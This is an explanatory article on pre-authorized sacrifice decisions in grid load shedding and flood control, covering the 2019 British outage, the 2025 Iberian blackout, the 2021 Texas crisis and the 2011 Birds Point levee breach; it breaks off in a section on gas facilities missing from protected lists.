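# Pre-authorized automated sacrifice decisions in flood control and grid load shedding

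## What it means to decide a sacrifice in advance

Power grids and flood defences sometimes survive only if someone loses power or has their land flooded. Operators usually write a rule for that choice beforehand, and an authority approves it. In the emergency, a relay, a computer or an official bound by a plan carries it out. Such rules govern electricity networks, storm-surge barriers, dams, and rivers with land reserved for flooding.

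On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and a wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output almost simultaneously. Seventy-six seconds after the strike, relays across Britain cut off about 1.1 million customers, according to the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, the company that then balanced the national grid. The regional distribution companies had chosen those customers in advance.

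On the night of 2 May 2011, Major General Michael Walsh, president of the Mississippi River Commission, had engineers blow up a levee in Missouri under a written operating plan. The river flooded 130,000 acres, mostly farmland. Near Cairo, Illinois, the US Geological Survey measured a drop in the water level of nearly half a foot in the first hour.

Both were sacrifice decisions, meaning choices to impose a loss on some people or places to spare a larger system or population. Both were also pre-authorized, meaning that someone had approved the choice before the emergency, as a rule with a stated trigger. Many losses in a blackout or flood are not decided this way. On the same evening in 2019, about 60 trains shut themselves down when the grid's frequency fell below 49 hertz (Hz), and Ipswich hospital lost power because of its own protection equipment. Nobody had decided to sacrifice either.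 Newcastle airport is harder to classify. The scheme did disconnect it, so its circuit must have been on somebody's list, but whoever listed the circuit may not have realized that this put the airport at risk. ESO afterwards asked for a review of the list in case it put critical sites at risk "inadvertently".

### Balance on a grid, room on a river

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators or batteries must supply electricity at the moment customers use it. Most large generators are heavy machines that spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When customers draw more power than the generators put in, the difference comes from the machines' momentum, so they slow down together and the frequency falls. An operator can therefore judge the balance of the whole system from the frequency alone.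 The frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the grid, so a relay in a remote substation can measure it too, without a message from a control room.

How fast the frequency falls depends on the size of the shortfall and the energy stored in the spinning machines. With a normal frequency *f*, a shortfall *ΔP* and stored energy *E*, the initial rate of fall is *f* × *ΔP* ÷ (2*E*). If a 50 Hz system with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses one gigawatt of supply, its frequency starts to fall by 0.125 Hz per second. It would reach 48.8 Hz in about ten seconds if nothing else responded.

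Operators hold reserves to stop the frequency from falling. ESO's reserves that day covered the largest single loss it expected, 1,000 megawatts (MW), but the system had lost 1,691 MW by the time the relays acted. The fall itself caused part of that loss, because about 350 MW of small generators disconnected when the frequency was changing so quickly. Large power stations on the European mainland must keep running down to 47.5 Hz, according to *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Below that they may disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole system can black out.

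Transmission lines carry power across the country at high voltage to substations, which supply regional distribution networks. Feeders then carry it to a neighbourhood or a single large site. A feeder is usually the smallest unit an operator can cut, and everyone on it loses power together. In much of continental Europe, the relays are placed higher up, where transmission meets distribution, so one operation can cut power to a much larger area than a few streets. Responsibility was also divided by layer, with ESO balancing the national system and the holders of 14 regional distribution licences arranging which of their circuits the relays would open.

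A similar balance applies to water, but it changes more slowly. Water that enters a stretch of river either flows out at the lower end or stays and raises the stage, the height of the water at a gauge. A reservoir can hold some back until it fills. Levees confine the flood to a narrower channel without storing any of it, so the same flow stands higher.

At Cairo, where the Ohio joins the Mississippi, large floods once escaped through a low gap in the Missouri bank, at up to 300,000 cubic feet a second. Levee builders had closed the gap by 1909. *Divine Providence* (Camillo, 2012) recounts that levees in the area then broke in 1912, 1913 and 1927. The 1913 breaks lowered the crest at Cairo by a little over three feet, and a single break in 1927 lowered the river there by two feet in less than a day. Each time, the water flooded land that nobody had chosen for the purpose. A floodway is land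 that a government sets aside, by law or easement, to take the water instead.

### The six parts of a rule

Every rule of this kind has a trigger, which is the measured or forecast value at which it takes effect. It also has an order of selection, which sets who loses first and who next, a device that carries out the action, and an authority that approved the rule. A person can usually override the rule by stopping, delaying or starting the action. Afterwards somebody reviews what happened, ideally somebody who can get the rule changed.

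| Part | British relays, 2019 | Missouri levee, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Frequency of 48.8 Hz | River at Cairo near 61 feet and still rising |
| Order of selection | Blocks of 5, 7.5 and 10 per cent of demand, on circuits preset by the distribution companies | One floodway, on the Missouri side |
| Device that acts | Low-frequency relays | Explosives in the levee |
| Approving authority | The energy regulator, Ofgem, for changes to the grid's technical code | Congress and the President for the floodway; the commission's president for the order to open it |
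| Override | None in practice before the cut; reconnection only on ESO's instruction | The general could wait; a court could have stopped him |
| Later review | Reports by ESO and Ofgem within five months | A history by the commission's own historian the next year |

The American flood trigger depends partly on human judgment. The U.S. Army's *Corps continues to fight historic Mississippi River flooding* (2011) placed the decision point where the stage "approaches 61 feet with a continued rise", or earlier if something threatened the levees. Someone has to judge what counts as approaching and whether a levee is in trouble. A relay set to 48.8 Hz needs no such judgment, but it responds only to frequency. When Spain and Portugal blacked out in April 2025, automatic load shedding (the deliberate disconnection of customers to bring demand down to supply) operated as programmed. ENTSO-E (2026)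 found that it could not stop the collapse because the underlying problem was excessive voltage, whereas load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of power.

Operators can override a pre-authorized sacrifice after it has been carried out as well as before. In 2019, two British distribution companies reconnected their customers before ESO had told them to, which could have destabilized the system again. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) records that they acknowledged a technical breach and agreed to pay £1.5 million between them. A rule about who loses power also has to cover how long they lose it, because local staff who can see that their own customers are off have a strong reason to reconnect them early.

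Review can be a national inquiry or routine paperwork. In June 2026, load shedding on the island of Newfoundland lasted only minutes. The utility typically files a report on each such incident with the provincial regulator, according to *NL Hydro Investigating Cause of Major Power Outage on Saturday* (Strickland, 2026).

### Four degrees of automation

The simplest device is a fuse plug, an earthen section of levee or dam that engineers build lower or weaker than the rest so that it gives way first at a known water level. It works without sensors or instructions. In his 1927 plan for the Missouri floodway, Major General Edgar Jadwin proposed lowering the levee by three to five feet so that the river would spill over and break through once it passed 55 feet at Cairo. The river may take days to rise that far, which gives people time to leave, but the levee then breaks without anyone making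 a further decision.

Engineers at the time doubted that the plug would fail when it was supposed to, and one predicted that it would take dynamite. According to Camillo, it did take dynamite in the flood of 1937, but a judge's order had kept the Army from lowering the levee, so that flood was not a fair test of the design.

Fixed relays are used when only seconds are available. The relay compares the grid's frequency with a threshold that an engineer has set, and opens a circuit breaker if the frequency is lower. ENTSO-E recommends that measuring the frequency, sending the signal and opening the breaker take no more than 150 milliseconds in total, and never more than 300.

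Some grids do this often. According to *What is Under Frequency Load Shedding?*, NL Hydro's notice to its customers in Newfoundland, it happens five to eight times a year, with a different block of customers losing supply each time, rarely for more than half an hour. The latest event to make the news was on 13 November 2026, when thousands lost power after a transmission line tripped (Connors, 2026, *Transmission line trip triggers power outages across island*). An earlier event cut off about 16,000 customers and 5 per cent of supply, and most customers were back within seven minutes (NL Hydro, 2023, *All Customers restored after System Event Interrupts Service for some Island Customers*). New Zealand's scheme works on a much larger scale, disconnecting about 32 per cent of the country's demand if frequency falls below 47.9 Hz, according to *Automatic under-frequency load shedding (AUFLS)*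 by Transpower, the national grid operator.

A computed decision is based on a forecast and made hours ahead. The Maeslant Barrier, a pair of gates each 210 metres wide, protects the Rotterdam area from the North Sea. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the barrier, explains in *Maeslant Barrier* that the gates close without human intervention when the predicted water level exceeds 3 metres above the Dutch datum near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. A closure also shuts the waterway to ships. The gates take up to two hours to fill and sink, so waiting until the water reached 3 metres would be too late. Acting early carries the risk that the forecast is wrong. A team stands by whenever the agency expects flooding and can intervene manually.

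Officials bound by a plan usually have days before they must act. On 21 April 2011 the National Weather Service's worst-case forecast first showed the river passing 61 feet at Cairo, with a crest around 3 or 4 May. Walsh gave his order eleven days after that forecast, which left time for new forecasts, a lawsuit and a good deal of advice.

In the last three of these cases, people keep more of the decision when there is more time to involve them. The sophistication of the device matters little, since a frequency relay applies a far cruder test than the Dutch computer and runs unsupervised. The fuse plug is an exception because it operates without anyone's approval on a river that gives days of warning, so the need for speed cannot be the only reason to remove people from a decision.

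### Why operators decide beforehand

On a grid, the need for speed would be enough reason to decide in advance whose power to cut. In 2019, the frequency had begun to recover when one more turbine tripped, and the relays acted 18 seconds later. Control room staff could not have chosen which streets to disconnect in that time, much less justified their choice.

A river flood usually leaves time to decide, and the worry is how people will use it. According to ProPublica's timeline of the Missouri decision, Army Corps of Engineers officials urged Walsh on 28 April, 30 April and the morning of 1 May to get the levee ready for demolition. He held off the first time, took only preliminary steps the second, and gave the order five hours after the third. Some of this delay may have been hesitation, but the forecast crest in the last days of April was still 60.3 feet, below the decision point, so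 someone following the plan would also have waited. By 2 May the forecast had reached 63 feet. Walsh recalled in Discover's *Getting Personal* that the decision was then clear, "but the angst level was very high", so the written threshold seems to have settled what he had to do without making it easier.

People who stand to lose will push back, especially when the water is already rising. In 1937 some residents of the floodway ignored the order to leave and tried to build the levee higher. Some were armed and threatened to stop the opening by force, and the governor of Missouri called out the National Guard to protect the crews. In 2011 the state's attorney general asked the Supreme Court to block the opening, but it refused to intervene. Decision-makers can feel pressure from their own ties to the area, too. R. D. James, a member of the commission that had to decide, told Defense Media Network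 that his family's land lay in the floodway and that he could not stop thinking about his neighbours. He said he also knew that federal law contained the decision points. In *Engineers blow levees to protect river communities*, Leipold (2011) reported for the Army's news service that, by the Army's own estimate, opening the floodway kept water off 2.4 million acres downriver. The people spared by the opening had no particular reason to contact officials that week.

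The equipment also has to be ready in advance. A technician must wire a relay to the right breaker and set it before it can protect anything, and engineers have to build a storm gate years before the storm. Walsh moved barges carrying 250 tons of explosives towards the levee two days before he used them, while insisting that he had made no decision. "It's not time-phased, it's condition-phased," he told reporters, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Corps general orders barges in position for possible Birds Point levee breach*. The legal preparation took far longer. The federal government finished buying the right to flood the land in January 1942, fourteen years after Congress had approved the floodway and five years after the Army had first opened it.

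## Automatic load shedding by frequency relays

When a grid loses more generation than its reserves can replace, relays disconnect customers in blocks until the frequency stops falling. This is called underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) in North America and low frequency demand disconnection (LFDD) in Britain. Each block, or step, has its own frequency setting and list of feeders. The physics is simple enough that an engineer can estimate a step's effect on paper, but it is much harder to predict what else on the network will react to the same fall in frequency.

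### The course of one operation

Suppose a large power station fails. The shortfall and the energy stored in the spinning machines set the initial rate of fall, which engineers often write as

df/dt = −f₀ × P ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here df/dt is the change in frequency in hertz per second, f₀ is the normal frequency and P is the power lost. S is the combined rating of the remaining machines. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which those machines could deliver their full rating using only their stored rotational energy. H × S is therefore the total stored energy, and the minus sign means the frequency falls.

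When a 50 Hz grid with H at 4 seconds and S at 30 gigawatts (GW) loses 2 GW of generation, its frequency falls at 50 × 2 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.42 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, where the British relays start to act, in about 2.9 seconds.

In practice, many motors draw less power as they slow, and ENTSO-E assumed in its 2014 study that demand drops by 2 per cent for each hertz the frequency falls. Operators also pay power stations, batteries and some large customers to adjust their output or demand automatically. In Britain, the quickest of these reserves must deliver within 10 seconds and a slower class within 30, according to Ofgem. In the example, the frequency could reach the relays' setting before much of that help arrived.

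At 48.8 Hz the first relays open their breakers. If demand in the example is 30 GW, a step of 5 per cent removes 1.5 GW, and the fall in frequency slows to about 0.1 Hz per second. The relays of the next step have a slightly lower setting and receive no signal about whether the first step worked. If it did, the frequency never reaches their setting and their breakers stay closed.

If frequency falls fast, the second step of load shedding may trigger before the first has taken effect. The first two British settings are only 0.05 Hz apart, and a fall of 0.42 Hz per second crosses that gap in 0.12 seconds. A relay and breaker that take 150 milliseconds, ENTSO-E's target, would still be opening the first feeders when the second step's relays triggered, even if the first step would have been enough. ENTSO-E recommends a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 Hz, which would allow 0.24 to 0.48 seconds at that rate.

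### Choosing the steps

A programme must shed enough load to restore the frequency, but not so much that generation exceeds demand. The surplus would make the frequency overshoot, and generators may then disconnect because it is too high. ENTSO-E compared 15 possible programmes with the existing European arrangements by simulating sudden losses of generation of different sizes. A programme passed if the frequency stayed below 50.2 Hz and settled within 0.1 Hz of normal after 40 seconds.

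A programme that started with small cuts and saved larger ones for severe losses, with steps of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 10 per cent, coped with large losses. But after losses below 10 per cent, which are far more likely, the frequency never settled acceptably. Four equal steps of 12.5 per cent overshot at times of peak demand. Programmes that could shed only 20 per cent in total failed to restore the frequency after large losses, and those that could shed 60 per cent mostly pushed it too high. The best three programmes had eight or ten equal steps adding up to 40 or 50 per cent.

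Adding steps improves the result only up to a point. Relay measurements can be off by up to 0.03 Hz in either direction, so steps with settings too close together may operate out of order. ENTSO-E suggested a maximum of ten steps.

The relay settings have to be coordinated with everything else that reacts to frequency. ENTSO-E set the first step at 49.0 Hz to give the reserves a full hertz in which to act. Operators can use part of that range to switch off the pumps at pumped-storage power stations, which use a lot of power and can stop without cutting off any households. The last step is at 48.0 Hz, half a hertz above the point at which large power stations may disconnect. Some relays respond to how fast the frequency is falling instead of waiting for it to reach a fixed level. This gains time, but a local fault can produce a false reading, so ENTSO-E would limit the method to networks that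 regularly import a lot of power.

All this assumes that generators stay connected while the relays operate. When the European grid split on 4 November 2006, its western part was short by about 8.9 GW. According to ENTSO-E, the low frequency then caused another 10.9 GW of generation to disconnect. A programme sized only for the first loss would have shed less than half the load needed.

Engineers then have to assign feeders to each step. They generally spread these feeders across the country, because cutting all the demand in one region would send its surplus power out over lines that might overload and disconnect. British distribution companies have to reduce demand as evenly as is practical across the points where they take power from the national grid. Utilities in Texas also have to manage a conflict between manual and automatic shedding, because a relay can't shed load from a feeder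 that an operator has already switched off.

### North American, European and British rules

The North American standard, PRC-006, specifies a result and leaves the steps to regional planners. It comes from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the continent's grids. The fifth version, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, requires planners to identify the parts of the network that might break away as electrical islands and to show by simulation that each island would survive a shortage of up to 25 per cent of its load. In each simulation, the frequency must stay between a lower and an upper limit curve for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. Planners must include generators that disconnect earlier than they should, and must repeat the simulation at least every five years.

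Britain's rules fix the share of demand shed at each step, as listed in *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by E3C, the committee through which government, the regulator and the industry plan for energy emergencies. In England and Wales, the nine steps shed 5, 5, 10, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 5 and 5 per cent of demand. Scotland's shedding starts at a lower frequency and stops at 40 per cent of demand.

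| | North America (NERC) | Continental Europe (ENTSO-E's 2014 advice) | England and Wales (E3C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal frequency | 60 Hz | 50 Hz | 50 Hz |
| First and last settings | Planner chooses | 49.0 and 48.0 Hz | 48.8 and 47.8 Hz |
| Number of steps | Planner chooses | 6 to 10 | 9 |
| Size of each step | Planner chooses | 5 to 10 per cent | 5 to 10 per cent |
| Total | Enough to survive a 25 per cent shortage | 40 to 50 per cent | 60 per cent |

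The percentages are not directly comparable, since the American one measures the shortage and the other two measure the demand that relays can cut. The British total is above the range that did well in ENTSO-E's simulations, though those represented a much larger grid. Britain's lowest setting was 47.0 Hz until 2007, when the industry narrowed the range because it worried that the lower steps would act too late in an extreme event. This brought the settings closer together, making a fast fall in frequency more likely to trigger several steps at once.

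### Britain, 9 August 2019

Less than six weeks before the blackout of 9 August, the British grid had survived a loss of the size it was supposed to survive. On 1 July a cable from Belgium failed while importing 1,000 megawatts (MW). Demand was 28 GW, compared with 29 GW on 9 August, and the energy stored in spinning machines was nearly the same. ESO reported that the frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. ESO held slightly more frequency response that day than the 1,022 MW it held on 9 August.

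The August loss was larger and grew over time. The Hornsea wind farm and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station together lost 981 MW. With the 210 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy that ESO reported, the formula gives an initial fall of 0.117 Hz per second. Some older small generators disconnect themselves at 0.125 Hz per second, because a change that fast can mean they have been cut off from the main grid. The disturbance from the lightning had also disconnected about 150 MW of other small generators, and including them raises the rate to 0.135 Hz per second. This is only a national average, but it suggests that this fairly small additional loss caused the older generators to disconnect.

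Ofgem counted at least 1,990 MW lost by the time the relays acted, about 300 MW more than ESO's running total:

| Loss before the relays acted | MW |
|---|---|
| Hornsea wind farm | 737 |
| Little Barford steam turbine | 244 |
| Small generators reacting to the voltage disturbance | 150 |
| Small generators reacting to the speed of the fall | 350 to 430 |
| Unexplained, while the frequency was low | 100 |
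| First Little Barford gas turbine | 210 |
| Small generators and other equipment disconnecting at 49 Hz (net) | 200 |

The reserves were nearly sufficient. They stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, 25 seconds after the lightning, and were delivering 900 MW six seconds later. Lower demand must have covered much of the remaining shortfall, since it would have dropped by about 520 MW on ENTSO-E's assumption of 2 per cent per hertz. Ofgem found that the fastest reserves delivered 17 per cent less than they should have, but did not think full delivery would have prevented the disconnections.

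When the gas turbine failed, the frequency took 18 seconds to fall from about 49.2 to 48.8 Hz. At that rate, more than two seconds separated each British relay setting from the next, so the first step had time to work. The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds. Nine seconds after the relays acted, staff at Little Barford shut down a second gas turbine for safety, removing another 187 MW, and the grid absorbed that loss too. Control room staff called up a further 1,240 MW. The frequency returned to normal less than five minutes after the lightning strike, and the last customers had power again at 17:37.

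The relays disconnected 931 MW and 1,152,878 customers, nearly 240,000 of them in London. They disconnected no one in northern Scotland, because the first step there is set at 48.6 Hz. They should have disconnected no one in southern Scotland either, but one company had entered the wrong setting, which cut off 22 MW and about 23,000 customers.

Besides Newcastle airport, the relays cut off two hospitals, whose back-up generators started. E3C reported that they also cut power to three London transport stations, at least two railway signalling sites, a water treatment works and the trains on the Wirral line near Liverpool. This complied with the grid code, which did not require distribution companies to protect any kind of customer from the relays. The equipment could not treat one site on a feeder differently from the rest. Ofgem found that some companies gave more thought than others to what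 was on the feeders they chose. The airport lost grid power for 18 minutes, and three days later it applied for protected status under a separate emergency code.

Much of the worst disruption affected people whose supply the scheme had not disconnected. Ofgem counted 29 stranded trains, fewer than ESO's first count of trains that shut down, and 22 of them needed a technician to restart. Railway companies cancelled 371 services. The train operator said the specification called for the trains to keep running for short periods at frequencies down to 48.5 Hz. Safety systems also shut down an oil refinery, which took several weeks to resume full operation. The relays were set to operate at 48.8 Hz on the assumption that other equipment could tolerate 49 Hz, but some of it could not.

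### Why a cut can yield less than planned

The first step should have removed 5 per cent of demand. It removed between 3.2 and 4 per cent, depending on how one measures demand, partly because the 5 per cent refers to peak demand in winter and this was August. According to Ofgem, the main reason was probably that some relays did not trigger. The frequency had barely crossed the setting before it recovered, and the code allows relays a margin of error.

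Small generators are a more serious problem. When engineers first designed these schemes, they could treat a feeder as little more than a group of customers, but many feeders now have solar panels, wind turbines or small gas engines connected to them. If customers on a feeder use 10 MW and its solar panels produce 6 MW, the feeder takes only 4 MW from the grid. Opening the breaker disconnects both the customers and the panels, so customers using 10 MW lose power to give the grid 4 MW of relief. If the panels produce 12 MW, the feeder exports 2 MW, and disconnecting it makes the national shortage 2 MW worse.

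Something like this seems to have happened on 9 August. According to Ofgem, the distribution networks shed 892 MW, net of the generation they knew about, but demand on the transmission system fell by only about 350 MW. Ofgem concluded that around 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment, and said the reasons still needed explaining. E3C thought the load shedding itself was the most likely cause, though it also mentioned possible modelling errors. If the estimate is right, the cut produced about two-fifths of the relief it should have.

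Some of the disconnected generators were under contract to help the frequency recover. The distribution companies had put them on feeders that the relays would cut, so the relays disconnected some of the reserves along with the customers. ESO could not easily have foreseen this. Most distribution companies recorded the output of small generators only every half hour, which was too infrequent to reconstruct an event that lasted minutes.

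ENTSO-E had described the problem five years earlier. It recommended excluding feeders with a lot of small generation when calculating how much load a programme can shed. It also expected relays to move closer to customers, where each breaker controls a smaller area and engineers can separate consumption from generation more easily. That means buying and maintaining many more relays. After the 2019 event, Ofgem and E3C called for a fundamental review of the British scheme. In ENTSO-E's simulations, even the best programmes became less reliable with large amounts of wind and solar power, so choosing better feeders may not be enough.

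### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The British scheme provided less relief than planned but still stopped the fall in frequency. The relays also operated in Spain and Portugal, but both countries' mainland grids blacked out completely. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

This collapse began with a problem with voltage, the electrical pressure on the network. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. A long transmission line produces reactive power when lightly loaded and absorbs it when heavily loaded. In May 2025, high voltages appeared in North Macedonia at times of low demand, when lines were live but carrying little power, according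 to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026).

In Spain, several protections against high voltage were weak at the same time. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Conventional power stations did not control the voltage effectively either. Operators had just dealt with an unrelated problem, slow swings of power across the European grid, by methods that reduced the flow on some lines and so raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. The network also had reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

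At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost immediately by 928 MW across several provinces. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further, to the point where more plants disconnected. Power Magazine puts the total at more than 2.5 GW in about 78 seconds, including smaller losses before the transformer tripped.

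The loss of so much generation caused a shortage of power, and the frequency fell. At 12:33:19 the Iberian grid began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe. Load shedding started within the same few seconds, and by 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The voltage had fallen to zero by 12:33:30, according to NESO, the successor to ESO in Britain.

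Shedding load is the right response to falling frequency, but it can make high voltage worse. When relays disconnect a town, the lines that supplied it carry less power, so they absorb less reactive power or start to produce it. The town's motors and transformers also stop absorbing it. Both changes raise the voltage in the rest of the network.

It is less clear how much this mattered on the day. The Spanish government's 2025 report suggested load shedding may have contributed to the surge, according to Enlit World. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, said shedding there had worked correctly but that it lacked the information to assess shedding on the distribution networks. ENTSO-E's March 2026 presentation of its panel's final report included a diagram of causes, which listed a further loss of reactive power absorption by "load & generators". That fits the mechanism,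 but the presentation did not quantify shedding's contribution.

The strongest version of the accusation, that load shedding started the cascade, is wrong because about 2 GW had already disconnected in the three main events before the relays began to act. Load shedding could have made the last few seconds worse, but the grid may already have been beyond recovery. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Iberia would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia. A larger H in the formula would have slowed the fall in frequency without removing its cause.

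The relays measured the frequency correctly, but their designers had wrongly assumed that a low frequency meant the grid needed less demand. ENTSO-E's 2014 simulations used a single average frequency for all of continental Europe and left out the effect of voltage on demand. ENTSO-E warned that local voltage problems and false trips could create situations the simulations had not covered, and that load shedding would sometimes fail to prevent a blackout. So engineers knew about these risks, but a relay that measures only frequency cannot adjust for them.

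The American standard partly addresses high voltage. It limits the ratio of voltage to frequency at generators during a simulated event. Where a programme calls for it, transmission owners must also have equipment that switches automatically to control high voltage caused by load shedding. In Spain, however, high voltage was the original problem, not a side effect of load shedding.

The expert panel recommended modernizing Europe's defence plans to take account of fast changes in voltage. Measuring voltage as well as frequency would be easier than writing a rule for which reading a relay should follow when the two conflict. On 28 April, the low frequency was a reason to disconnect customers, but the high voltage was a reason to keep them connected.

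## Rotating blackouts and the lists of protected circuits

Relays deal with shortages that develop in seconds. Other shortages build up over hours, as power stations freeze or run out of fuel, and the operator can see that supply will fall short that evening or for several days. Staff then disconnect a group of feeders themselves, and after a few hours they reconnect it and disconnect another. Engineers call this manual load shedding, and most other people call it a rotating or rolling blackout. It lets the operator share the outages among customers, which a relay cannot do. How evenly the outages are shared depends on how many feeders are available to take a turn.

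### How an order reaches a feeder

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances the grid that serves most of the state, and utilities disconnect customers on its orders. When ERCOT orders them to shed 1,000 MW, software divides the total among them in fixed shares. Oncor's share is 36 per cent and CenterPoint's is 25 per cent, so they must shed 360 MW and 250 MW. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation and other reliability bodies.

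Each utility then rules out the feeders that supply protected loads, which Texas calls critical loads, such as hospitals, police stations and water works. It also rules out the feeders wired to underfrequency relays. These feeders carry at least 25 per cent of demand in Texas and must stay live so that the relays have load to cut. The remaining feeders are the rotation pool.

Staff can open most breakers from the control room, but they have to send a crew to open the others, which takes much longer. Utilities usually cut more load in total than ordered, because each makes sure it sheds at least its share. Reconnecting a feeder after a long outage in cold weather is difficult because heaters and motors that normally run at different times all start together, and the feeder can draw far more than its usual peak.

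The shares, the protected list and the relay feeders are settled before the emergency, and in some countries the order of rotation is too. Control room operators decide how much to cut and when. If there is no fixed order, utility staff also choose among the eligible feeders, and they have to improvise if those run out.

### The arithmetic of taking turns

If every feeder in the pool takes an equal turn, the share of time each one spends without power is

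fraction of time off = load shed ÷ rotation pool

In an illustrative grid with 70 GW of demand, utilities reserve 25 per cent, or 17.5 GW, for the underfrequency relays, and another 24.5 GW is on feeders with protected loads. That leaves 28 GW for rotating blackouts. If the operator has to shed 20 GW, each feeder in the rotation is off 71 per cent of the time, or about 17 hours a day, although the grid as a whole has lost only 29 per cent of its demand.

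| Load shed | Pool of 28 GW | Pool of 20 GW | Pool of 45.5 GW, with the relay feeders released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 18% of the time off | 25% | 11% |
| 10 GW | 36% | 50% | 22% |
| 20 GW | 71% | 100% | 44% |

If the pool shrinks to 20 GW, rotation stops because every feeder in it has to stay off. Adding the relay feeders to the original 28 GW pool would reduce each feeder's time off from 71 to 44 per cent, but the grid would have less automatic protection while it was already short of power.

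Protection is also imprecise because it covers a whole feeder. If a hospital uses 1 MW on a 10 MW feeder, its neighbours, who use the other 9 MW, keep their power too, and customers on the feeders still in the rotation wait longer for theirs to return. FERC and NERC recommended that utilities consider installing remotely controlled switches partway along feeders, so that staff could cut power to the side branches and leave the hospital connected.

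The calculation applies to each utility separately, because each has to meet its fixed share of the load cuts from its own feeders. A city utility with many hospitals and pumping stations can run out of circuits to rotate while its neighbours are still rotating theirs. This happened to Austin Energy in 2021. Its general manager said that the only circuits left to shut off served critical loads, so the utility could not restore power to customers who had already lost it.

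### Texas, February 2021

On the evening of 14 February 2021, demand in Texas reached 69,871 MW, a winter record. From about 10 p.m., the cold disabled roughly another 6,000 MW of generation in three hours. ERCOT could import little more than 1,000 MW from neighbouring grids. It called on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand in an emergency, then ordered the first load shedding at 1:20 a.m.

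| Time, 15 February | Frequency | Total load shedding ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Recovering (59.689 Hz at 1:57) | 10,500 MW |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. Texas generators may disconnect to protect themselves after nine minutes at that level, and about 17,000 MW of them would have done so. The first step of the underfrequency relays was set at 59.3 Hz, and the lowest frequency ERCOT recorded was 59.304 Hz. A few relays operated anyway because the frequency was so close to their setting, cutting 276 MW. The frequency was low enough to keep the generators' timers running but too high to trigger the other relays, so only the control room's orders could raise it.

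If the 17,000 MW had been lost, the frequency would have plunged and the relays would have operated. They were required to cut 25 per cent of demand, about 15,400 MW at that moment, which would not have covered the loss. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, a preliminary summary of the inquiry, recommended better coordination between relay settings and generators' time delays.

By 2:30 a.m. the grid was stable and ERCOT had let utilities restore 1,500 MW. Then more power stations failed and demand rose. Load shedding reached 20,000 MW by 7 p.m., and ERCOT ordered the last of the load restored at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February, nearly three days after the shedding began. More than 4.5 million people lost power during the storm, some for as long as four days. Fallen lines rather than load shedding caused some of the outages. At least 210 people died. FERC and NERC linked most of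 the deaths to the power outages, with causes including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Texas utilities had planned for much smaller and shorter cuts, and ERCOT had dropped its load-shedding drills for that winter because of the pandemic. Some utilities could not rotate the outages at all, so the same customers went without power for many hours or days. ERCOT's operators several times advised utilities to cut feeders from the second step of the underfrequency scheme. FERC and NERC accepted this as the lesser evil but would have started with the last step, because it has the lowest frequency setting and is the least likely to be needed.

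Some of these relay feeders could probably have been rotated without weakening the automatic scheme. At one utility, relay feeders came to carry more than 60 per cent of the remaining demand. Suppose a utility has 100 MW of demand, 30 MW of it on relay feeders. If it sheds 40 MW from the other feeders, the relay feeders carry 30 of the remaining 60 MW, or half, which is twice the required share. If the relays then operated, they could cut so much demand that the frequency overshot. A utility that could measure this surplus during the emergency could add it to the rotation. FERC and NERC recommended that utilities look into doing so.

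The cold also hit two neighbouring grids, the Southwest Power Pool and the southern part of the Midcontinent system, but they fared much better because together they could import nearly 13,000 MW from the east. Each shed load for a few hours to cover generation shortages, peaking at 2,718 MW and 700 MW respectively.

### The gas facilities missing from the list

Many Texas power stations burn gas, and many of the wells and processing plants that supply it run on electricity. When a utility cuts power to a processing plant, less gas reaches the power stations. Some stations then reduce output or stop, and the grid operator has to shed more load, which may include more processing plants.

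The effect compounds. If every 100 MW of load shedding leads to the loss of 10 MW of generation, an operator who sheds 100 MW has to shed another 10 MW, which leads to the loss of 1 MW more, and so on, for a total of about 111 MW. If the loss were 50 MW per 100 MW shed, the total would be 200 MW.

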